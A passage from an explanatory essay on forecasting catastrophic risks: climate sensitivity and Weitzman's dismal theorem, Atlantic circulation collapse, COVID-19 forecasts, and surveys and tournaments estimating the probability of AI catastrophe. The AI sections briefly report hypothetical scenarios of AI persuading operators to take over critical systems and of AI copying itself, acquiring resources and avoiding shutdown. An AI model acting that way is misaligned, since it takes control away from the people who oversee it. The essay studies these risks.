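As with backup generators, multiplying is correct only if the parts are independent. Researchers use the same climate simulations to interpret all three kinds of evidence, so a flaw in the simulations could affect more than one. Sherwood and colleagues found one shared error that would push two estimates the same way. The tropical oceans have warmed in a pattern that the simulations did not fully predict, and this matters both for the historical record and for the studies of clouds. They recalculated the 90% range from those two kinds of evidence alone, and allowing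 for the shared error widened it only from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. They also repeated the main calculation with evidence removed or assumptions changed:

| Evidence and assumptions | Median | Value with a 1 in 20 chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 3.1°C | 4.7°C |
| All evidence, with fat-tailed errors | 3.1°C | 4.9°C |
| All evidence, starting with every sensitivity equally likely | 3.5°C | 5.7°C |
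| No past climates | 3.3°C | 6.4°C |
| No process studies, starting with every sensitivity equally likely | 3.7°C | 6.9°C |

The median moves by 0.6°C across these cases and the upper value by 2.2°C. Part of the difference comes from what the analyst assumes before seeing the evidence. The main calculation starts with every strength of feedback equally likely, which makes very high sensitivities improbable, whereas starting with every sensitivity equally likely gives them more weight. This choice affects the result because the data are weak at the upper end. Sherwood and colleagues considered the last row too extreme to be plausible, because it leaves out much of what physicists know about the climate.

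A simulation's match with past warming can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because modellers know how much the world has warmed and may have discarded versions of their models that did not match. Sherwood and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by relying on observations and detailed process models that nobody had adjusted to fit the temperature record.

### New evidence in 2025 and 2026

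The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, in 2021 gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a 90% range of 2 to 5°C. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (Lewis, 2025) defends a recalculation that used Sherwood and colleagues' basic framework but changed some of the statistical methods and input data. It gave a median of 2.16°C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C. The top of that range is barely above Sherwood and colleagues' median, so expert judgement still matters a great deal even in a field with plenty of data.

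Satellite measurements have since made such low values harder to defend. The Earth now absorbs more energy from the Sun than it sends back to space, and the gap has been growing. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared satellite data from 2001 to 2023 with a large set of climate models. The growth of the total gap does little to constrain sensitivity, because it combines two opposing trends. The Earth is absorbing more sunlight, but it is also giving off more heat as it warms. Both trends were much too weak in the models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C. A sensitivity of 2.5°C would fit the sunlight data only if the models underestimated the effect of falling air pollution by at least half.

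That result does not limit the upper end, because the models with sensitivities of 4°C or more gave widely scattered trends. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) looked at the average size of the gap instead. Models with sensitivities between 3 and 5°C fitted best, though most of the 30 models tested still underestimated how fast the gap was growing. *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, also from 2026, bases its conclusion on newer research on clouds. The recent work has therefore mostly strengthened the case against a mild outcome, without making a severe one much less likely.

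Climate sensitivity describes only the response to a given amount of carbon dioxide. Warming also releases more greenhouse gas from wildfires, thawing permafrost and wetlands, and most models omit these emissions. They could add 0.2 to 0.4°C by 2100, according to a study described in *Overlooked Climate Feedback Loops Could Make Global Warming 30% Worse* (Lapointe, 2026). Current policies would lead to about 2.9°C of warming by then, but Hausfather (2026) warns in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk* that warming could reach 4°C if climate sensitivity is high and these feedbacks are strong.

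### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought the upper tail could matter more to climate policy than anything in the middle of the range. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he called the mathematical result behind this view the "dismal theorem".

The theorem concerns how much people will be able to consume in about two centuries, after climate damage. Let *C* be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let *Y* be its natural logarithm. If consumption stays the same, *Y* is 0, and ruin corresponds to a large negative *Y*. Suppose *Y* follows a bell curve. If economists knew the curve's width, they could calculate the chance of any degree of ruin, and that chance would fall extremely fast as the ruin got worse.

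Forecasters have to estimate the width of a bell curve from a limited number of observations, and a wide curve can produce a few closely grouped results by chance. Careful forecasters therefore average over all the widths that could have produced the data, giving more weight to those that fit better. The widest curves get little weight and hardly affect the middle of the average, but they supply almost all of the probability far from the centre, where the narrow curves have practically none. The resulting average is a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve.

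The table compares a bell curve with a Student t distribution that has the same scale and five degrees of freedom, about the number appropriate for six observations. One unit is the bell curve's standard deviation.

| Distance above the centre | Chance of exceeding it, bell curve | Chance of exceeding it, Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 4 units | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 190 |
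| 6 units | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,100 |

Six observations would not be enough to distinguish these two curves, because nearly all the data would fall where the curves agree. But the probability of an outcome beyond six units differs between them by a factor of almost a million.

The theorem also needs an assumption about how bad ruin is. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/*C*^η to someone whose consumption is *C*, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, someone living on half of today's consumption values an extra unit four times as much as we do, and someone living on a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much.

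Because *C* equals e^*Y*, the value 1/*C*^η equals e^(−η*Y*), which grows exponentially as *Y* becomes more negative. To find the average value of an extra unit in the future, economists multiply this by the probability density *f* of each outcome and add up the results:

average value = ∫ e^(−η*y*) *f*(*y*) d*y*.

Under a bell curve, *f* shrinks faster than the exponential grows, so the total is finite. Under a Student t distribution, *f* shrinks only like a power of *y*, which the exponential eventually outgrows, so the total is infinite. When η is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but with any finite number of them it still falls like a power, so the total stays infinite.

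Weitzman did not believe that society should pay an infinite price, so he set a minimum level of consumption, which he linked to the value that people place on the survival of civilisation. The minimum is 1% of today's level if that value is about a hundred times a year's consumption per person, and 0.1% if it is a thousand times. The price is then finite, but it depends heavily on a minimum that nobody knows how to set. Weitzman concluded that vagueness about tail probabilities is a reason to take them more seriously, whereas many economists had treated it as a reason to ignore them.

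To show that the tail might matter in practice, Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity. The average suggested a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. After allowing for the greenhouse gases that warming itself releases, he rounded the figures to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

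### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One is that the loss must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus thought unrealistic. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. A society that behaved as the theorem assumes would pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

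The tail of consumption must also be fat enough for the average loss to be infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below 1/*x* of its normal level is proportional to 1/*x*^α, a power law like those for epidemics. The loss at that level grows like *x*^(η−1), so the average loss is infinite only if η is at least 1 + α. Weitzman's version always gives an infinite average loss because it puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme ruin far more likely than a power law for consumption itself would.

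Nordhaus then estimated α from the economic history of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, mostly because of wars or swings in commodity prices. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on which disasters he counted. With α at 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is twice the value Weitzman used and higher than economists usually find.

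These data show how often single countries collapse while the rest of the world can still trade with them and send aid. They include no collapse of the world economy. Nordhaus thought that climate damage could hardly match the economic effects of the Second World War, which is a judgement about outcomes missing from the data. His estimate of α is useful evidence against assuming an infinite loss, but it is an extrapolation, like those from small terrorist attacks to human extinction.

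His criticism of the temperature figures is stronger. If one study has ten measurements and another has 10,000, the average of their margins of error depends mostly on the smaller study, while pooling the data gives a margin close to that of the larger one. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of studies that used partly independent data, so he gave too much probability to extreme warming. Sherwood and colleagues later combined the evidence itself, and the value with a 5% chance of being exceeded fell from Weitzman's 7°C to 4.7°C, or 5.7°C on the less favourable starting assumption.

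Nordhaus also argued that ice cores put an upper limit of about 12°C on climate sensitivity. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over the last 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, a simple comparison of the two exaggerates how much warming the gas causes, so the true sensitivity must be lower than the comparison gives. A firm limit removes the infinite tail from the probability distribution for temperature. But Weitzman had already replied that this would not limit the damage, because nobody knows what 10°C of warming would do to a society.

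Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, and no measurement has shown that they are true. But his criticism doesn't refute the more modest claim that an estimate of expected damage can depend mostly on the part of the curve with the least data. When Sherwood and colleagues replaced many of their bell curves with Student t distributions, the value with a 5% chance of being exceeded rose by only 0.2°C. That is reassuring about outcomes with a 5% chance, but the table above shows that the two kinds of curve diverge at much rarer outcomes.

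Nordhaus suggested a practical check. Suppose planners must decide how close to a fault line people may build. They can work out the safe distance for earthquakes that happen once in a hundred years, then once in a thousand, and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, the extreme tail does not matter to the decision. If it keeps growing, the planners have no stable answer, even if they have good data on ordinary earthquakes.

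### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Climate sensitivity describes a gradual response, but parts of the climate might change abruptly. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. If it collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder and tropical rainfall would shift. In 2021, the IPCC had only "medium confidence" that the circulation would not collapse before 2100.

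In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to predict the date of the collapse from statistics. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. They looked for these two warning signs in sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic since 1870, which they used as a substitute because continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004. They found both signs and extended the trend to the point where the circulation would lose its stability. They estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

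Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. The method assumes that a tipping point is approaching, that the past trend will continue, and that temperature in one region represents the whole circulation. It also relies on old temperature records with gaps, because ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century. Researchers filled these gaps statistically, which can change the size of the fluctuations the method measures. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for such uncertainties, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

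The 95% range from 2025 to 2095 therefore described the uncertainty only if the model and the data were suitable. Ord and colleagues found the same gap in the collider reports, although here allowing for error makes an early collapse look less certain, which doesn't show that the circulation is safe. Because the critics had 150 years of data, they could repeat the calculation and find out how little the date could be trusted.

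### How COVID-19 forecasts scored

In the spring of 2020, researchers set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect forecasts from many teams in the same format. Each team gave a range of probabilities for the number of deaths in each state in the coming weeks, and anyone could score the forecasts once the deaths had been counted. The Hub also combined the teams' forecasts into a single ensemble forecast.

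Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 27 models in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. About two-thirds of them did better than a simple baseline forecast that recent numbers would continue. The ensemble was more consistently accurate than any individual model. Errors grew with the forecast horizon and were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week.

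COVID-19 deaths were easier to forecast than cases, because most people who would die in a given week were already ill the week before. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts were least reliable when cases were rising and hospitals most needed a warning. A 95% range should contain the result 95% of the time, but fewer than half of the results fell inside it while cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves.

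An epidemic model can be right about how the virus spreads and still predict the number of infections badly, because the effects of small changes in behaviour compound. If each infected person infects 1.2 others and each round of infection takes five days, new infections rise to 4.3 times their starting level after eight rounds, or about six weeks. If people become slightly more careful and each infected person infects 0.9 others, a quarter fewer, new infections fall to 0.43 times their starting level, a tenth of what they would otherwise have been.

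Researchers could measure how long people stayed infectious by following patients and their contacts, and for a given variant this period changed little from month to month. How often people met changed with government rules, the weather, fatigue, the news and the epidemic itself, since people stay at home when they hear that hospitals are full. People may also respond to a forecast, so a frightening prediction can turn out wrong because they acted on it. New variants brought changes in the virus that models based on earlier waves did not include.

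For longer periods, modellers often described what would happen under stated conditions. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States if neither governments nor individuals acted to slow the virus, a scenario the team thought unlikely. Both did act, so the death toll can't show whether the projection was right. Like other warnings of preventable catastrophes, such a projection can help a government decide to act, but it can't be tested once the government does.

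### Where the data help

Data proved most useful for finding mistakes. CESM2, an American climate model, had an unusually high sensitivity. Recent warming is weak evidence against high values, so reproducing it would not have shown whether the model's sensitivity was realistic. Researchers used the model to simulate the last ice age, because an overly sensitive model makes that period far colder than the physical evidence indicates. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a proposed set of tests for climate models, the simulation helped them understand that the high sensitivity was an unintended result of flaws in how the model represents small-scale cloud physics. *ClimateBench v2.0* therefore requires an ice age simulation.

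The ice age let scientists test a model under conditions very different from those of the last century, and so lower the probability they gave to a very high climate sensitivity. No such record exists for the damage that 6°C of warming would do to a modern economy, and past epidemics do not show how people would behave in one that killed a tenth of the population. Accurate forecasts of weekly deaths are not evidence about that behaviour. Climate scientists and epidemiologists can defend their central estimates with data, but anyone estimating the probability that warming or a pandemic will destroy a civilisation still has to assume how quickly probability falls as outcomes become more extreme.

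## Forecasts and surveys of AI catastrophe

Climate scientists can check their models against the last ice age, but nobody can check a model of an AI takeover against an earlier takeover. Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are therefore personal judgements. People in the AI industry call such a figure a "P(doom)", meaning someone's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. A month earlier, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic had put it above 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support that figure. (Shendruk also restates it as a chance "by 2030", which cuts the period from ten years to about four.)

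People who announce a P(doom) are self-selected, so their figures don't show what informed people in general believe. Researchers have tried to measure those beliefs with a forecasting tournament and surveys.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

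Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. If you expect the others to work hard at finding the right answer, your best strategy is to look for it too. The method worked about as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tried it on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it depends on people getting closer to the truth when they try harder, and on their having no easier way to guess what the others will say. The organisers later found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

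The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | A quarter answered below | Median | A quarter answered above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight. The experts disagreed even more with each other, by a factor of 48 between 0.25% and 12%. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument, although they could earn money for persuading others.

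In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters wrote down. They found few quantitative models, especially for what would happen after someone built a powerful AI. The forecasters' ideas included AI taking over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and AI leaving the Earth alone to look for resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it gives the forecasters' hunches more authority than anyone else's.

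### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute then studied why people disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study of 22 people, some "concerned" about AI and some "sceptical". During the study, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% in the sceptical group.

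Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. To move a sceptic from 0.1% to 20%, a piece of evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and few events before 2030 would be that informative.

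The groups had heard each other's arguments at length, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain much of the gap. They differed more about how the world works in general, including how quickly societies change and how well they adapt. They were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics' median probability was 30%, and the concerned group's 40%, for a set of outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the study, discussed this finding in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The figures show that many of the sceptics didn't regard AI as harmless, but the thousand-year question covers more kinds of harm than the first one, so they don't show that the groups disagree only about timing.

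### What AI researchers answer

Tournaments are small, and their participants have agreed to spend months on the subject. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) instead wrote to everyone they could find who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 responses in October 2023, from 15% of the people they reached. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

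| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

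The last row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and chance would rarely produce a gap this large between the two means, about 2.7 standard errors. The same pattern appeared in 2022. Perhaps people gave the more specific question a higher probability because naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine.

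Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but not an even chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2116. In another study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first listed the odds of some rare events, such as 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

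Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts that respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny probability. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she points out that a person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, although they had presumably had more chances to compare AI with other rare dangers. These points answer the worry about rounding well, but they don't explain why the median was twice as high for the question about losing control.

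Nonresponse is a separate problem. If everyone who ignored the survey would have answered below 5%, then fewer than one in ten of the people Grace and colleagues contacted would give 5% or more. The evidence against this is indirect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they feared AI, and their median was also 5%.

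Surveying a different group can change the answer far more than these biases probably did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people attending a Harvard event on the subject, whose median answer beforehand was in the 40 to 60% range. The question differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried already. A lower estimate came from a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, who gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

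Someone can also publish AI research without having studied how AI might cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The 5% median is therefore weak evidence that the true chance is near 5%. It mainly shows what AI researchers believe, and it refutes the claim that hardly anyone who builds AI takes extinction seriously.

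A newer survey suggests that researchers have become more worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and only 35% chose a slower one. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is unclear. We also can't infer how probable respondents think a catastrophe is from whether they want to slow down.

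### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of AI catastrophe, but not to forecasting it as research. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that officials who act on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. Nobody has data that would let a government choose between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of extinction, but the difference matters. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify drastic measures, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000.

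Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and they then work among others who share that belief. The two suspect that a high P(doom) has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community. They acknowledge that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

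Forecasters have replied with a version of Ramsey's point that every decision is a bet. AI Impacts applies it to governments, which must guess at a technology's harms and benefits whether they regulate it or rush it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected in a comment on their essay that if the uncertainty is too great to justify restrictions, it also seems too great to justify that prediction.

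Stating beliefs as numbers can also reveal a contradiction that would go unnoticed in phrases like "almost certainly not" and "I would worry more." Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a chance of one in a million. They also see a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid, and say that after such an attack they would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000. Scenarios that include the attack then contribute 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the probability of catastrophe. That is ten times their overall estimate, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

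Forecasters have also had some success with unusual events. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and about 70% two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. But forecasters had many earlier invasions to draw on and could watch the troops assemble.

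Forecasts of extinction are also hard to interpret because they usually include whatever people will do to prevent it. If astronomers were sure that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but we would still need the deflection programme. Another reader of the essay pointed out that analysts can at least calculate the asteroid risk without any human response. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is can therefore give different probabilities if only one of them expects governments to react in time.

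These replies justify asking forecasters for numbers and checking whether the numbers are consistent with each other, but not using a survey median in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measurement.

### Can a track record expose exaggerated fears?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on the forecasters with the most accurate records when nobody can justify a number directly. They argue, with a supporting calculation, that a record of ordinary forecasts would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers.

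Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, on events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of the better score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration in practice.

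They use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event scores −0.01 if it does not happen and −4.6 if it does. Call the true probability *p* and G's lower limit ε, here 0.01. F and G differ only when *p* is below ε. If the event then happens, F's score minus G's is ln(*p*/ε), which is negative because F gave the event less chance. If it does not happen, F gains about ε − *p*. The average lead per question is therefore

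*D* = ∫₀^ε [*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (ε − *p*)] d*p* = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4,

or 0.000025.

That tiny lead has to overcome luck. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer *different* questions, so one of them may simply get more surprises. Each forecaster's score has a variance of 1/4 per question, so the difference has a variance of 1/2. After *N* questions, F's expected lead is *ND* and its standard deviation is √(*N*/2). For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

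*N* = 1.645² × (1/2) / *D*² ≈ 2 billion.

This is higher than their figure because they worked only with rough orders of magnitude.

But a tournament can give both forecasters the *same* questions. On 99% of them F and G then give the same answer and get the same score, so luck on those questions cancels out. What remains is the luck on questions where *p* is below 1%. The variance of the difference is now approximately

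∫₀^ε *p* (ln(*p*/ε))² d*p* = ε²/4,

which happens to equal *D*. The number of questions needed falls to

*N* = 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

This calculation assumes that F's total lead follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation because only about five of the relevant unlikely events would happen in that many questions. Correcting for this raises the number to about 140,000. For the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a trillion also falls to around 100,000.

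A hundred thousand questions are still far too many for a human tournament, but nearly all of them concern events that provide no evidence about G's habit. The organisers would need only about 1,400 questions if they could restrict the test to events with true chances below 1%. For events with true chances far below 1%, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for clean records gives an even smaller number. If G assigned 1% to each of 300 independent events and those forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened. Organisers could therefore detect exaggeration of rare dangers by asking enough questions about them.

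Finding those questions is harder than it looks from the calculation, because organisers don't know the true probabilities in advance. Human forecasters would also get tired, though computers wouldn't. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and somebody could give them thousands of questions about rare events. But no number of questions can fix the reference class problem. A forecaster who is excellent on earthquakes, coups and bank failures may still be wrong about AI.

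Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% will get the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. For a single event, 5% is the probability that follows from being undecided between the two figures. It looks inflated if you treat the lower figure as the person's real belief.

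### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked much sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI did better than most participants had expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across these four questions, the superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

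The four results are not independent, because one fast trend in AI lies behind them all. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. Over all the questions they answered, including those on climate and nuclear weapons, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. They did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected much more progress than there was in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

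Later forecasts of AI have also often been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table combines some of Todd's cases with one from the institute's surveys.

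| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |
| Todd: a score of 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
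| AI experts in spring 2026: AI completes software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The last row comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a panel that the institute surveys regularly. Task length is the time a human expert would need to complete the task. When the panel began answering on 20 April, the record task length was 1.5 hours. By the time the survey closed three weeks later, an Anthropic model had raised the record by most of the increase that the median expert expected for the whole year.

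The same forecasters still gave distant dates for more general AI, meaning systems that outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the superforecasters expected it in 2047. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact on society since the previous summer, the superforecasters by more.

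Some forecasts were about right, and at least one was too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for most of its benchmarks were close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised this to about 75%. Forecasts therefore erred in both directions, though those of large groups were much more often too low. As recently as the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

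### From progress to catastrophe

A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 depends on the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then and on the chance of catastrophe if it does. Past underestimates of AI progress are direct evidence only about forecasts of the first chance, so people who made them did not necessarily underestimate the danger too.

Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and catastrophe a 0.76% chance if it did. Becoming certain that powerful AI will arrive would raise the estimate to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Mistaken expectations about progress could explain the whole gap only if the superforecaster had given powerful AI about a 1 in 8 chance of arriving. For someone who already gives it an 80% chance, like the median superforecaster in the 2026 panel, certainty would raise the estimate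 by only a quarter.

Faster progress could also make catastrophe more likely if powerful AI arrives, because researchers and governments would have less time to prepare. That is a reasonable argument for raising an estimate, but benchmark scores don't indicate by how much. Effects on society have also sometimes lagged behind capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A catastrophe would be an effect on society, and forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores may underestimate such effects, overestimate them or get them about right.

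The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations close to zero. With so few questions, only some of them about AI, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. But the result doesn't support citing superforecasters' records as a reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or citing the same forecasters' mistakes about AI as proof that the risk is high. Their record does undermine one common reason for low estimates, the belief that powerful AI is too far away to matter.

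### A warning without a number

Some experts give their judgement in words. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, November 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

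Such a statement avoids false precision, but listeners have to supply the number themselves. A 10% chance of losing control of the world is high compared with the risks people accept from nuclear reactors, though 10% is low in a weather forecast. Giving a number doesn't prevent misunderstanding either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

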